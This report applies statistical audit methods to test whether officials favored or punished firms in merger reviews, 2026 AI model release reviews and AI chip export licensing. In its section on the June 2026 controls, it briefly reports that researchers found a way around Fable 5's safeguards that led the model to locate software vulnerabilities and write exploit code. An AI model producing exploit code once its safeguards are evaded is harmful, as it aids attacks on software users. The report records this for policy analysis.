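| Whose representatives | Type of deal | Chance of early termination | Length of review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquirer's | All | Up 12.1% | 5.8 days shorter |
| Target's | All | Down 8.1% | 3.6 days longer |
| Acquirer's | Hostile | Up 19.3% | 7.6 days shorter |
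| Acquirer's | Friendly | Up 1.1% | 6 days shorter |
| Target's | Hostile | Down 14.1% | 13 days longer |
| Target's | Friendly | Up 3.9% | 13 days shorter |

Two passages in the paper reverse the direction of the early-termination results, but its regression tables support the directions given here. The percentages seem to be relative changes, so a 12.1 percent increase would raise a 47 percent chance of early termination to about 53 percent. The researchers found no significant effect for mergers that posed little threat to competition.

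The longer reviews for targets have two possible explanations. Members of Congress might oppose any takeover that threatens jobs at home, or they might be doing what the target's managers want. Managers usually want a friendly deal cleared quickly and a hostile one stopped. Mehta and colleagues favor the second explanation because the effect for targets changed direction between hostile and friendly deals.

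That comparison is less reliable than the overall result. It includes only 126 hostile deals that were likely to reduce competition, and the researchers counted any deal not labeled "friendly" as hostile. Friendly deals were almost three times as common, so two opposite effects of 13 days should have made targets' reviews shorter on average. The overall estimate is that they were longer. The number of mergers classed as likely to reduce competition also falls from 547 to 481 between the two analyses, without explanation.

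All these figures come from the 2017 working paper and are best treated as provisional. The abstract of the published version, *The Politics of M&A Antitrust* (Mehta, Srinivasan and Zhao, 2020), gives no figures but reports that acquirers and targets with powerful representatives got relatively favorable results. It also adds voters' interests and ideology to the possible reasons members of Congress get involved.

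### When a representative leaves the committee

States with senior committee members may differ from other states in ways that affect mergers, so Mehta and colleagues looked at what happened when a member left a committee. They found 54 departures and used the 25 that seemed unrelated to local conditions. Of these, 23 were transfers to other committees and two were due to death or illness. They excluded election defeats because a weak local economy could make a politician lose the seat and also change how the agencies view a merger with a struggling local company.

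They compared 252 mergers by acquirers that lost a representative on the committees with 190 similar mergers by acquirers that kept theirs, over the two years before and after each departure. Relative to the others, reviews became about 4 percent longer for acquirers that lost a representative, and about 13 percent longer when the merger was likely to reduce competition. The effect was statistically significant when a senior member left but not when a junior one did, as one would expect if influence comes with seniority.

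This is much better evidence of cause than the first comparison, but it has gaps. The two groups appear to have had similar trends before the departures, but with only two earlier years there was just one year-to-year change to compare. The mergers also differed before and after a departure. A company might attempt riskier deals while it has a powerful friend on the committee and safer ones after the friend leaves, which would hide some of the effect. The study also left out mergers that companies abandoned during the review, some of them probably because officials had privately told the companies to expect a refusal.

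The researchers also ran a placebo test, which repeats an analysis where no effect should exist to see whether the method finds one anyway. They replaced the judiciary committees with other powerful congressional committees. These committees did not predict better results, as they should have if companies from influential politicians' districts simply had better lawyers or easier mergers.

The test would be more convincing if none of those committees had power over the merger agencies. The researchers' list includes the Appropriations Committees, which approve the agencies' budgets, and the Senate Commerce Committee, which considers nominees to the FTC. These committees showed no effect, which makes it less likely that members of Congress influence reviews by threatening budgets. Officials may instead be responding to the people who question them at hearings. Mehta and colleagues acknowledge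 that they can't tell whether politicians applied pressure or officials anticipated what the politicians wanted.

### Why the effect on time looks small

Six days is very little in a review that averaged 139 days. Mehta and colleagues suggest two reasons committee ties might change the result of a review more than its length. Officials may do the same analysis and reach a friendlier conclusion, or they may do less analysis and delay the announcement so the review looks thorough. In either case, an auditor who had only the dates would miss most of the favoritism.

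But the effect on time was probably larger than the researchers reported. Their model uses the natural logarithm of the number of days. A one-standard-deviation increase in an acquirer's seniority lowers that logarithm by 0.017 × 11.47, or about 0.195, which shortens the review by about 18 percent, or about 25 days from the average of 139. The researchers appear to have divided 0.195 by the average logarithm, 4.63, to get 4.2 percent, and then taken 4.2 percent of 139 days. The same calculation reproduces their other figures in days. Converted correctly, the target's effect is about 18 days instead of 3.6. The estimates were statistically significant either way, but the effect may not be small enough to need explaining.

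The time they measured also seems to include a lot of waiting that had little to do with the agencies. The median time from announcement to decision was 104 days, even though nearly half the mergers received early termination, which by definition comes within the waiting period. Officials who want to help a company can't shorten the time between its announcement and its filing. In a later sample of large deals, Fidrmuc, Roosenboom and Zhang (2018), in *Antitrust merger review costs and acquirer lobbying*, found that this was typically 13 days and that early terminations came about 12 days after filing.

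Early termination has also become a less reliable sign of favorable treatment. The agencies suspended it on February 4, 2021 (Edwards, 2022), so for a time no company could get it, whatever its connections. The trade association ACT's *M&A Review in the AI Era* (2026) says the suspension ran from 2020 to 2024. An auditor who relied on that starting date would wrongly place mergers from 2020 in the suspension period.

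Fortes and Brown (2025) reported in *Early terminations of US merger period being granted at the last minute* that the agencies were granting early terminations again by September 2025, but sometimes only just before the waiting period was due to expire. They suggested that the agencies might be short of resources or might want to look quick. An early termination on day 29 would get the best score on Mehta and colleagues' scale but would save the companies only a day.

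Merger policy has also changed. Antitrust officials in the second Trump administration have publicly distanced themselves from the previous administration's efforts to deter mergers, according to ACT. If reviews have become easier for everyone, companies that support the president will have done better in 2025 than in 2024 even without favoritism. A study of politics in recent reviews would therefore have to compare these companies with others over the same months.

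### Lobbying before and after a deal

Lobbying is harder to study than committee departures because companies choose when to do it. Fidrmuc and colleagues examined 370 deals worth at least $100 million that companies announced between 2008 and 2014. The agencies sent second requests in 62 of them and formally challenged 24. Companies had good reason to try to avoid a second request, because deals with one took an average of 237 days from announcement to completion, compared with 98 for the others, and the acquirer's shares fell by about 2.8 percent around the time of the request.

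Acquirers that had lobbied more in the year before the announcement were less likely to face a challenge. They were more likely to have the waiting period expire normally, but also more likely to get a second request that did not lead to a challenge. Because the probabilities of all possible results must add up to 100 percent and the agencies challenged only 6.5 percent of deals, more lobbying must also have been linked in this model with fewer early terminations, the fastest result.

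After a merger is announced, cause and effect are even harder to separate. Acquirers lobbied less when they received early termination and more when the review was difficult. Fidrmuc and colleagues consider it equally likely that companies lobby because they expect a "rough ride".

The researchers tried to avoid this problem by using each company's lobbying from more than two years before the announcement, when it had probably not yet planned the deal. Companies that had lobbied heavily even then were less likely to face a challenge. This makes it unlikely that the deal caused the lobbying. But companies that can afford to lobby for years may also hire better antitrust lawyers, which could also explain the result. The departure of a committee member is stronger evidence because the company did not choose it.

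The study also shows that a filing date can make a review look shorter than it was. In 46 deals, the companies withdrew their filing just before the 30 days ran out and filed again, usually to give officials more time. This let 31 of the deals avoid a second request. An auditor who recorded only the second filing would miss the first month of review.

### Foreign buyers in Europe

The European Commission reviews large mergers that affect Europe, and American critics have long accused it of protecting European companies. It blocked General Electric's purchase of Honeywell in 2001 after American regulators had approved the deal. Researchers disagree about whether such cases are part of a pattern.

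Aktas, de Bodt and Roll (2004), in *Market response to European regulation of business combinations*, found that the Commission was no more likely to intervene when the buyer was foreign, but that investors expected intervention to cost foreign buyers more. Aktas, de Bodt and Roll (2007), in *Is European M&A Regulation Protectionist?*, then tested whether the Commission was more likely to intervene when a merger would hurt European companies by increasing competition.

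The share prices of the merging companies' European rivals can indicate how investors expect a merger to affect competition. If a merger creates a monopoly that can raise prices, rivals can usually raise theirs too, so their shares should rise. If their shares fall, investors probably expect tougher competition, which is good for customers. Among 290 mergers from 1990 to 2000, the European Commission was more likely to intervene against a foreign buyer when European rivals' shares had fallen. A regulator that wanted only to protect competition should have been less likely to intervene in those cases.

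*Market reactions to European merger regulation* (Aktas, de Bodt and colleagues, 2011) added 184 mergers from 2001 to 2007 and found no significant bias of this kind in that period. The change began around 2002, when a European court overturned three of the Commission's decisions to block mergers and criticized its economic analysis. The rulings may have made officials more careful, but work on reforming the merger rules had begun in 1999, so the rulings may not fully explain the change. The study could also have missed a weaker bias because it included only 184 later mergers.

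Bradford, Jackson and Zytnick, in *Is EU Merger Control Used for Protectionism?*, examined a much larger set of more than 5,000 mergers from 1990 to 2014 and found no evidence of systematic protectionism. Bradford (2023) later summarized this finding in *Can EU merger control resist the turn towards protectionism?*

Both findings could be right. Suppose the Commission normally intervenes in 5 percent of mergers, but in 25 percent when a foreign buyer threatens a European rival. If 50 of 1,000 foreign purchases pose such a threat, the average rate for foreign buyers is 6 percent, which is hard to distinguish from 5. An auditor of AI decisions should therefore ask in advance when officials would have a motive to be unfair. A government that wanted to protect a favored developer might treat most of that developer's competitors normally and delay only the model that threatened its best product.

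### Testing for retaliation after a public dispute

The same design can test whether officials punished an AI developer after a dispute. The auditor has to choose the event and write down its date before looking at any review times. A dispute can have several possible dates, such as those of a private refusal, a critical speech, an official's angry reply and a lawsuit. If officials did nothing wrong and the auditor ran independent tests on four dates, there would be about a 19 percent chance that at least one result would look significant at the 5 percent level. The best date is usually the day the officials in charge of the reviews learned of the dispute, which may be weeks before the public did.

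Mehta and colleagues excluded departures that might share a cause with merger decisions, and an auditor should be just as selective about which disputes to use. A slowdown after a quarrel over immigration or a campaign donation is suspicious because the quarrel has no bearing on whether a model is safe. A quarrel over safety testing is less useful because it might reveal something that would worry a neutral reviewer. The closest equivalent to a committee departure would be the resignation, for unrelated reasons, of an official who had protected the developer.

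Reviews already under way on the event date fall into both periods. Suppose a developer files on May 1, the dispute begins on June 1, and officials approve the model on August 1. An auditor who sorts cases by filing date would count all 92 days as "before", which would make the earlier reviews look slow and hide any retaliation. A better method is to count 31 days as before the dispute and 61 as after it, and compare the approval hazard in the two periods.

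The next step is to check earlier trends. The table shows how many days longer one developer's reviews took than other developers' in two invented cases.

| Quarter | 4 before | 3 before | 2 before | 1 before | 1 after | 2 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden change | 6 | 7 | 6 | 7 | 15 | 16 |
| Steady increase | 2 | 5 | 8 | 11 | 14 | 17 |

In both cases the gap averaged 6.5 days before the dispute and 15.5 days after it, so difference-in-differences gives an estimate of nine days. In the first case, something changed at about the time of the dispute. In the second, the gap had been growing by three days a quarter all along, and the dispute made no visible difference. The growth may have occurred because the danger from the developer's models was increasing faster than the danger from its competitors' models.

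A single very slow review just before the dispute can also mislead the auditor. If that review prompted the developer to complain, the developer's next reviews will probably be faster because such long waits are rare. The average wait could then fall after the dispute even if officials were retaliating. The auditor should check whether the result changes when that review is left out.

The hardest problem arises when a security event occurs at about the same time as the dispute. Officials dealing with Anthropic, for example, cited a way around its model's safeguards. Dates alone can't show which of the two caused a decision, but the two may affect different decisions.

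| Decision | If officials are retaliating | If the model has a security flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Release of the flawed model | Slower | Slower |
| Release of the developer's much weaker model | Slower | Little change |
| Federal permit for its data center | Possibly slower | No change |
| Release of a competitor's model with the same flaw | No change | Slower |
| County zoning decision for its data center | No change | No change |

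The second and fourth rows are the most informative. If officials delay even the developer's harmless products and ignore the same flaw in a competitor's model, the flaw is a poor explanation for the delays. The data-center permit is weaker evidence, because the officials who issue it may not know or care about the dispute. The zoning decision is a placebo test. If it was also delayed, the developer might have started filing worse applications, perhaps because its legal staff were busy with the dispute.

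Two more placebo tests don't require data on other kinds of decision. The auditor can pretend the dispute began six months earlier and use only data from before the real date, or pretend a developer with no dispute had one. If either test produces a gap as large as the real one, the method is picking up ordinary variation. A placebo test that shows no such gap is reassuring only if it included enough cases to detect one.

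The 25 committee departures happened in 17 states and in different years, so one unrelated event is unlikely to explain them all. A developer may have only one dispute with the government, so a review delay that follows it could be a coincidence. If the two sides later settle, the auditor can study a second event. If reviews return to normal soon after the settlement, that would be good evidence that the dispute caused the delay, unless the developer fixed a security flaw or accepted new safety conditions as part of the deal.

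## Drawing conclusions from a handful of firms: AI model releases in 2026

The US government intervened in the release of two developers' models in June 2026. The public record of release reviews has grown slowly since then and does not give the exact date on which any developer submitted a model. The usual statistical tests require far more reviews than AI developers produce, so an auditor must rely heavily on reading individual cases.

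### The public record so far

This table lists the main events. It is not a full list of the models released in 2026.

| Date (2026) | Who acted | Event | Related dates still unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2 | President Trump | Signs the executive order on release review | None |
| June 9 | Anthropic | Releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners | Start and end of earlier government testing |
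| June 12 | Commerce Department | Puts export controls on both models, and Anthropic withdraws them | When officials learned of the way around Fable 5's safeguards |
| June 26 | Commerce Department | Allows Mythos 5 for a small group of US organizations | None |
| June 26 | OpenAI | Starts a limited preview of GPT-5.6 at the government's request | Submission (officials first saw the model around late May) |
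| June 30 | Commerce Department | Lifts the controls, and Fable 5 returns on July 1 | None |
| July 7 | Unnamed source | Confirms that officials have cleared GPT-5.6 | The day officials decided |
| July 9 | OpenAI | Releases GPT-5.6 to the public | None |
| About August 1 | White House | Finishes its review framework but doesn't publish it | When officials began to apply it |
| September 22 | Anthropic | Launches Claude Opus 5.5 | Submission and clearance |
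| September 22 | OpenAI | Launches GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | Submission and clearance |
| September 30 | Google | Shows Gemini 4 Argon to a few cybersecurity partners | Submission, clearance and public release |
| October 28 | Google | Launches Gemini 4 Carbon | Submission and clearance |
| Unknown | xAI and Meta | Any release that officials reviewed | All |

The June dates are the firmest. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that the controls ended on June 30 and that customers regained access to the model on July 1, which explains why press reports disagree. For GPT-5.6, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) was published on July 8, but its source had confirmed the clearance on July 7. OpenAI launched the model publicly on July 9, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026).

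From September on, the data are almost entirely launch dates. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported the launches of September 22. *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4* (Mills, 2026) is the source for Google's first step, showing Argon to partners. Two weeks later Google published a safety post, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), but Argon may have been released publicly on a different date. The Carbon date is from *Google debuts flagship Gemini 4 Carbon model with cybersecurity upgrades* (Deutscher, 2026).

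xAI and Meta stay in the table with blanks. The framework may not cover their models, officials may have cleared them quietly, or the companies may have skipped the review. An auditor can't choose between these explanations without the framework's text, which the government has refused to release. In October Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, still listed the models it covers among the things outsiders did not know.

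### What officials said they were doing

Officials cited national security as the reason for the controls on Anthropic's models. An official told Bloomberg that the June 12 letter came from the Commerce Department (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026)). The letter gave no details of the concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic later explained that Amazon researchers had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one.

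When the controls ended, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5" and to secure "alignment across the US Government", as quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Fortune (2026) took him to mean that Fable had to be aligned with US interests. But his words suggest that agencies may have spent some of the 18 days reaching agreement with one another. An auditor would want to know which reading is correct, because the time agencies take to agree depends on the agencies, not on how dangerous the model is.

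The request to OpenAI came from two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy. A source quoted in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) said the offices intervened because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability. Lutnick also wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model.

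The White House denies that it approves releases. An official told Axios about GPT-5.6 that "no such permission is required or granted", and an official told CNBC that decisions on timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies" (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*). These statements agree with the June order, which disclaims licensing, but they are hard to reconcile with Lutnick's word "approve". They also conflict with a remark that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly made to employees, that the government was "approving access customer by customer" (McNeal (2026), in *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*). OpenAI's milder public announcement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, says only that the company had shared its partners' participation with the government.

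Because of this disagreement, it is safer for an auditor to record "clearance reported" and "public release" as separate events and to call neither a government decision. If the developer chose its own release date, it caused part of the wait.

Critics think the denial is a formality. The Center for American Progress argues that the controls on Anthropic served as an implicit threat to every other developer, so OpenAI hardly agreed freely to a "voluntary" request. Representative Lori Trahan complained that the administration was "deciding company by company who gets access" (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, called the system "opaque, almost vibes-based" in remarks that PYMNTS reprinted. A court would have much less to strike down in an informal request than in a mandatory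 licensing scheme. Just Security notes that the order cites no statute that could support mandatory licensing and says courts would quickly stop an attempt to impose it without one.

The critics are right that officials had real power over releases in June, since a binding order took Fable 5 off the market, but that doesn't show whether officials used the power unevenly. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) took OpenAI's treatment as a sign that officials were no longer singling out Anthropic. That may be right, but officials who had singled out Anthropic two weeks earlier would also have had a reason to restrict a competitor, to look fair.

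### Nineteen days and twelve days

Fable 5 was unavailable for 19 days, and GPT-5.6 spent about 12 days in limited preview before Axios reported its clearance. The two figures measure different things, so they don't show that officials treated Anthropic about 60 percent worse.

| Measure | Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Government testing or previews before launch | Some weeks | About a month |
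| Days under a binding order | 18 | 0 |
| Days after launch when no customer had access | 19 | 0 |
| Days when only selected customers had access | 0 | 13 |

Anthropic's 19 days began when officials acted against Fable 5, which had been on sale for three days. OpenAI's 12 days began when around 20 companies received GPT-5.6, which the government had already been previewing for a month. Counted from late May, when officials first saw it, GPT-5.6 took about six weeks to clear. A comparable figure for Fable 5 can't be calculated because Anthropic says only that it worked with government testers in the weeks before launch.

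The developers also accounted for some of the time. Anthropic spent part of the 18 days training a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The classifier now blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases. The order barred only foreign nationals from using the models, but Anthropic cut off everyone because it could not reliably check customers' nationality in real time.

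The closest thing to a common measure is the delay relative to each developer's own plan. That would be 19 days for Fable 5 and 13 days for GPT-5.6, which Altman said OpenAI had planned to open to everyone on June 26. The GPT-5.6 figure assumes his account is accurate, but Axios reported that the company had thought it might need to stagger the release.

### Shuffling the labels

Suppose the auditor eventually gets complete dates for 12 reviews, three of them firm A's, and A's three are the longest. A permutation test measures how likely that would be if the firm labels were assigned at random. The auditor keeps the 12 review times fixed, reassigns the labels in every possible way, and counts how often A fares at least as badly as it actually did. Of the 220 ways to choose which three reviews belong to A, only one gives A the three longest, so the probability is 1/220, or about 0.5 percent.

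The method works with very small samples and doesn't require review times to follow a bell curve. But it assumes that any of the 12 times could just as easily have belonged to any firm. That is false if A's models are more dangerous than the other firms', or if A happened to file when the testers were busiest.

One remedy is to shuffle labels only among similar reviews. Suppose the 12 reviews fall into three periods with different rules, with four reviews in each, and A has one review per period. That gives 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 arrangements. If A's review was the slowest in every period, the probability of that result under random shuffling is 1/64, or about 1.6 percent. The evidence looks weaker than before, but it rests on a more plausible assumption.

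A more cautious auditor would compare only the firms' averages. With five firms, a named firm would have the longest average by chance one time in five. This test doesn't account for the size of the gap, so the probability would still be 20 percent if A averaged 300 days and the others 30.

### Reviews of the same firm

The two answers, 1/220 and 1/5, are so far apart because the first treats A's three reviews as independent. A firm's reviews usually aren't independent, because the same lawyers prepare its filings, the same engineers build its safeguards, and a weakness in one model often remains in the next.

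Some of the reviews in 2026 overlapped even more than that. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model, and a single letter covered both. OpenAI launched three versions of GPT-5.6 together after a single reported clearance. Suppose the auditor's 12 "reviews" were really four launches by four firms, each with three versions that waited equally long. The three longest times would then all belong to one firm, and the chance that it was A would be one in four. The auditor should count each decision once, however many products it covers.

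Separate launches by the same firm can still resemble one another. Statisticians call this clustering and estimate how much information it costs with the formula

effective number of reviews = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the total number of reviews, m is the number per firm, and ρ is the share of the variation in review times that comes from lasting differences between firms. If five firms have 20 reviews each and ρ is 0.2, the 100 reviews give an estimate of the usual review time about as precise as 21 independent reviews would. Even with a thousand reviews per firm, the equivalent number of independent reviews would not exceed 25.

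Comparing each firm with its own past, as difference-in-differences does, removes lasting differences between firms, but the sample is still only five firms. Even if regulators treat all five alike, a named firm still has a one-in-five chance of showing the largest increase after an event. To lower that chance to 5 percent by ranking whole firms, an auditor would need at least 20 firms.

### How many reviews it would take

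An auditor can work out in advance how many reviews would reveal a doubling of review time. The answer depends on how much review times ordinarily vary. Since a doubling is a ratio, it is easiest to work with the natural logarithm of the number of days:

reviews per firm ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / (ln 2)²

The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5 percent threshold and the 0.84 to an 80 percent chance of detecting the doubling. The spread, σ, is the standard deviation of the logarithms. If σ is 0.8, the formula gives 21 reviews. A small correction raises this to 22, because the auditor estimates the spread from the same data.

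| Assumed spread (σ) | Where two-thirds of reviews fall if the median is 30 days | Reviews needed from each of two firms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 18 to 49 days | 10 |
| 0.8 | 13 to 67 days | 22 |
| 1.0 | 11 to 82 days | 34 |

The true spread for AI models is unknown because no complete review time is public. At four reviewed models a year, a firm would need five and a half years to reach 22 reviews, longer than a presidential term. With three reviews per firm and a spread of 0.8, the test would detect a doubling of review time only about 13 percent of the time. Comparing firm A with four other firms at once would lower the requirement to about 14 reviews from each. Extreme treatment is much easier to detect, and four reviews from each of two firms would probably reveal a tenfold slowdown.

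These figures are optimistic because they assume no lasting differences between firms that are unrelated to selective treatment. If ρ is 0.2, as in the clustering example, some firms will normally wait much longer than others. Even with unlimited reviews from two firms, the auditor could tell a doubled wait from an ordinary difference only about 23 percent of the time.

### Borrowing information from the other firms

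A firm with two slow reviews may have been unlucky. Partial pooling allows for this by moving each firm's average toward the average for all firms, and by moving it further when the firm has few reviews. The firm's own average gets the weight

w = τ² / (τ² + s²/n)

Here τ is the standard deviation of firms' typical review times, s is the standard deviation among reviews of the same firm, and n is the firm's number of reviews. Suppose the overall average is 30 days, τ is 10 and s is 20. Firm A has two reviews averaging 60 days, so its weight is one-third and its pooled estimate is 40 days. Firm B has eight reviews averaging 45 days, so its weight is two-thirds and its estimate is also 40 days. Firm A's average is higher, but it is pulled further toward the overall average because it is based on fewer reviews.

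Five firms are too few to estimate τ well. Even if the auditor knew every firm's true average, an estimate of 10 days would be compatible with a true τ of anywhere from about 6 to 29 days. Depending on τ, A's pooled estimate could range from 35 to 54 days.

A more serious objection is that partial pooling treats the firms as draws from one bell curve. If officials are fair to four developers and hostile to the fifth, the method will pull the fifth developer's estimate toward the others and hide some of the hostility. An auditor looking for retaliation against one firm should report its raw average next to the pooled estimate.

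### Testing every firm, and testing again

Some firm will have the slowest reviews even if all firms are treated fairly. If an auditor tests five fairly treated firms separately at the 5 percent level, the chance that at least one looks mistreated is about 23 percent, assuming the tests are independent. The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 1 percent for each firm. Firm A's result of 1/220, or about 0.45 percent, would meet that threshold. But if the auditor also tests each firm's routing and the conditions attached to its approvals, there are 15 tests and the threshold falls to 0.33 percent, which Firm A's result doesn't meet.

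The auditor does not need to correct for testing several firms if they name one firm beforehand for a reason unrelated to its review times. Anthropic is the obvious candidate, because the Pentagon declared it a supply chain risk in February, before release review existed. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) noted that the June controls had raised questions about a link to that feud, which allies of the administration denied. An auditor who became suspicious because of the controls cannot also count them as proof, so a fair test would use only what happened afterward.

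A growing record creates a similar problem, because rerunning the test after each new launch adds another chance of a false alarm. With five evenly spaced tests of the accumulating data, the chance of at least one false alarm rises from 5 percent to about 14 percent, and with ten tests to about 19 percent. Medical trial researchers deal with this by fixing the number of tests in advance and using a stricter threshold, such as 1.6 percent for each of five tests. An auditor could plan one test a year. Testing whenever a developer complains is the worst schedule, because developers complain just after slow reviews.

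### Reading the cases side by side

When the data are inconclusive, the auditor can check whether officials applied their own stated reasons consistently. This requires only two or three well-documented cases, and the June models are a good place to start.

If the bypass that Amazon found was the reason for the controls, similar models should have caused similar concern. Anthropic reports that many less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could reproduce the one demonstrated exploit. Anthropic has an interest in this result, but Alex Stamos, a security expert at Stanford, also reviewed Amazon's analysis. According to O'Brien, he told reporters that it showed no risks beyond those of other public models.

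This makes the bypass on its own a weak reason for the controls. But Fable 5 runs on the same underlying model as Mythos 5, so even a harmless bypass might have made officials worry that a worse one was possible.

GPT-5.6 is a closer match for Fable 5 than GPT-5.5 is. According to OpenAI, it was competitive with Anthropic's earlier Mythos Preview on a test of exploiting software flaws. Yet officials sent OpenAI a request and Anthropic a binding order. An innocent explanation is that OpenAI had not yet launched GPT-5.6, so officials could get what they wanted by asking.

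The most important question is whether officials also asked Anthropic before acting. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, has said that Anthropic refused safety requests. Anthropic says the letter arrived at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon and took effect at once. Emails and call logs from June 9 to June 12 could show who is right. If Anthropic refused a request like the one OpenAI later accepted, that would explain much of the difference in treatment. If nobody asked, officials skipped a step for Anthropic that they took for its main competitor two weeks later.

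Possible favoritism toward OpenAI deserves the same attention. Around the start of July, OpenAI floated giving the government a 5 percent stake, worth $42.6 billion, according to PYMNTS's *White House Signals Hands-On Approach to Oversight of AI Systems*. Officials cleared GPT-5.6 within days. The timing looks bad, but Altman had previously discussed similar government stakes in all the leading AI companies, and OpenAI had said before the preview began that it expected a broad release within weeks. The auditor would need to determine whether the officials who cleared the model knew of the offer and whether testing had already finished.

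The September launches provide some evidence of equal treatment. Anthropic and OpenAI released new models on the same day, and the Office of the National Cyber Director reportedly asked both to withhold the models from British government testers until American officials had finished their own tests. A senior official described this as the policy for "every new frontier model", according to Kelly. The shared launch date does not show that the two companies waited equally long, because one might have submitted its model weeks before the other. But an auditor can test the stated policy by checking whether officials made the same request of Google, which showed Gemini 4 Argon to partners eight days after those launches.

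When comparing cases, an auditor has so many details to choose from that they can build a story of persecution or of careful regulation out of the same events. It helps to write down, before seeing any new documents, which facts would count against the suspicion, and to have someone with no stake in the answer measure how dangerous the models are. The Commerce Department's testing center might have supplied that measure, but PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that officials there had been asked to report informally to a White House office. An auditor should therefore separate test results from before and after that change and look for outside tests of the same models.

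## Testing export licenses for AI chips

Chip export licenses are easier to test statistically than model releases because each case starts with a formal application and leaves a file. These files are normally confidential, but in November 2026 a House committee published some for chips bound for China. They contain much more information about who received licenses than about how long applicants waited or which ones officials rejected.

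### How an application moves through the government

The seller applies for a license to the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security. The 1995 executive order on export licensing sets a series of deadlines that add up to 90 days.

| Step | Days allowed | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| The Bureau checks the application and refers it to the Departments of Defense, State and Energy | 9 | 9 |
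| The departments recommend approval or denial | 30 | 39 |
| If they disagree, the Commerce official who chairs an interagency committee decides | 14 | 53 |
| A department that objects can appeal to a committee of assistant secretaries | 5 to appeal, 11 to decide | 69 |
| A department can appeal again, to a cabinet-level board | 5 to appeal, 11 to decide | 85 |
| A department can appeal to the President | 5 to appeal | 90 |

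If a department misses its 30-day deadline, the order treats it as having no objection. The seller has no similar protection, because an application that passes 90 days stays pending.

An application can also stall without missing any deadline. The deadlines pause while officials wait for information from the seller, check on the buyer abroad or seek assurances from a foreign government. The Bureau can also return an application "without action", which is neither an approval nor a refusal, and the deadlines start over if the seller applies again.

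Negotiating license conditions also takes time. In early 2026, Commerce showed Nvidia its proposed conditions for selling the H200 chip to China. Nvidia's top lawyer collected comments from the Chinese companies Alibaba and ByteDance and passed them on to the agencies, according to The News International's *Alibaba, ByteDance's unexpected role in US Nvidia chip policy revealed* (2026). It is unclear whether Commerce adopted any of them. An auditor would want to know whether Nvidia's competitor AMD had the same chance to comment, but couldn't tell from review times.

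The departments' recommendations matter as much as the dates. Robbins, Schmitz and Larson (2026) reported in *Commerce Department under pressure for delaying export controls on Nvidia chips* that Commerce had cleared Chinese companies to handle Nvidia chips despite concerns from cabinet officials and intelligence agencies. If Commerce overrode objections to Nvidia's applications much more often than objections to AMD's, that would be a reason to suspect favoritism even if both companies waited equally long.

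### How long licenses usually take

Export licenses took an average of 62 days in 2025, up from 38 in 2023, according to Bureau reports to Congress cited in China Daily's *License delays taking toll on US companies* (2026). This average covers all kinds of exports, so it is a poor benchmark for advanced chips going to China. If it includes only completed applications, as such figures usually do, it also leaves out stalled applications.

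*Stagnated American export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* (Zheng, 2026) describes much longer waits. In July 2026, the US-China Business Council, an association of American companies that do business in China, surveyed companies and received 31 responses, mainly from the technology, manufacturing, energy and healthcare sectors. China Daily reported that 66 percent of respondents had licenses pending for at least three months, and 31 percent had licenses pending for one to two years. More than half said earlier administrations took one to three months to process comparable licenses.

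These percentages are shares of companies, not of applications. If only 5 percent of applications took longer than three months, a company with 20 applications would still have a 64 percent chance of at least one such delay. The survey therefore does not show that most licenses are late.

Some of the results probably don't describe all 31 companies either. The survey found that 95 percent complained of long reviews and 73 percent had lost sales to Chinese competitors, but neither figure matches a whole number of companies out of 31. Both fit a group of 22, as 21 and 16 companies, and 22 of 31 is 71 percent, which is the share that reported delays on licenses for China. The council may have asked these questions only of companies that had already reported a delay.

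Companies with delays also had more reason to respond. *America's China Licensing Regime Now Helps Beijing* (2026), a commentary that itself criticizes the licensing system, advises treating the council's numbers as "a complaint, not a neutral audit". CSIS's *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process* found similar problems, but its survey also had only 31 respondents, recruited through technology industry associations, and some companies may have answered both surveys. CSIS kept its respondents anonymous, so an auditor can't use the answers to compare firms. The two surveys are reasonable evidence that many exporters face long waits, which makes it harder for any one of them to claim that its own wait was a punishment.

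Approval rates are harder to find. In 2021, the same House committee released figures on applications to supply two blacklisted Chinese companies. Officials had approved about 69 percent of the applications for Huawei and about 90 percent of those for the chipmaker SMIC, according to Androbreak's *SMIC Huawei received several U.S. export licenses*, which summarizes a Reuters report. These rates cover other products under older rules, so they can't serve as a baseline for AI chips, but they show that the committee can publish approvals as a share of applications.

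### What the House committee released

The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) reports that companies asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China and that the Bureau approved more than 879,000. The approvals date from December 2025 to May 2026 and cover Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. The table lists what the committee and news accounts have reported from the documents.

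| Field | Reported from the documents |
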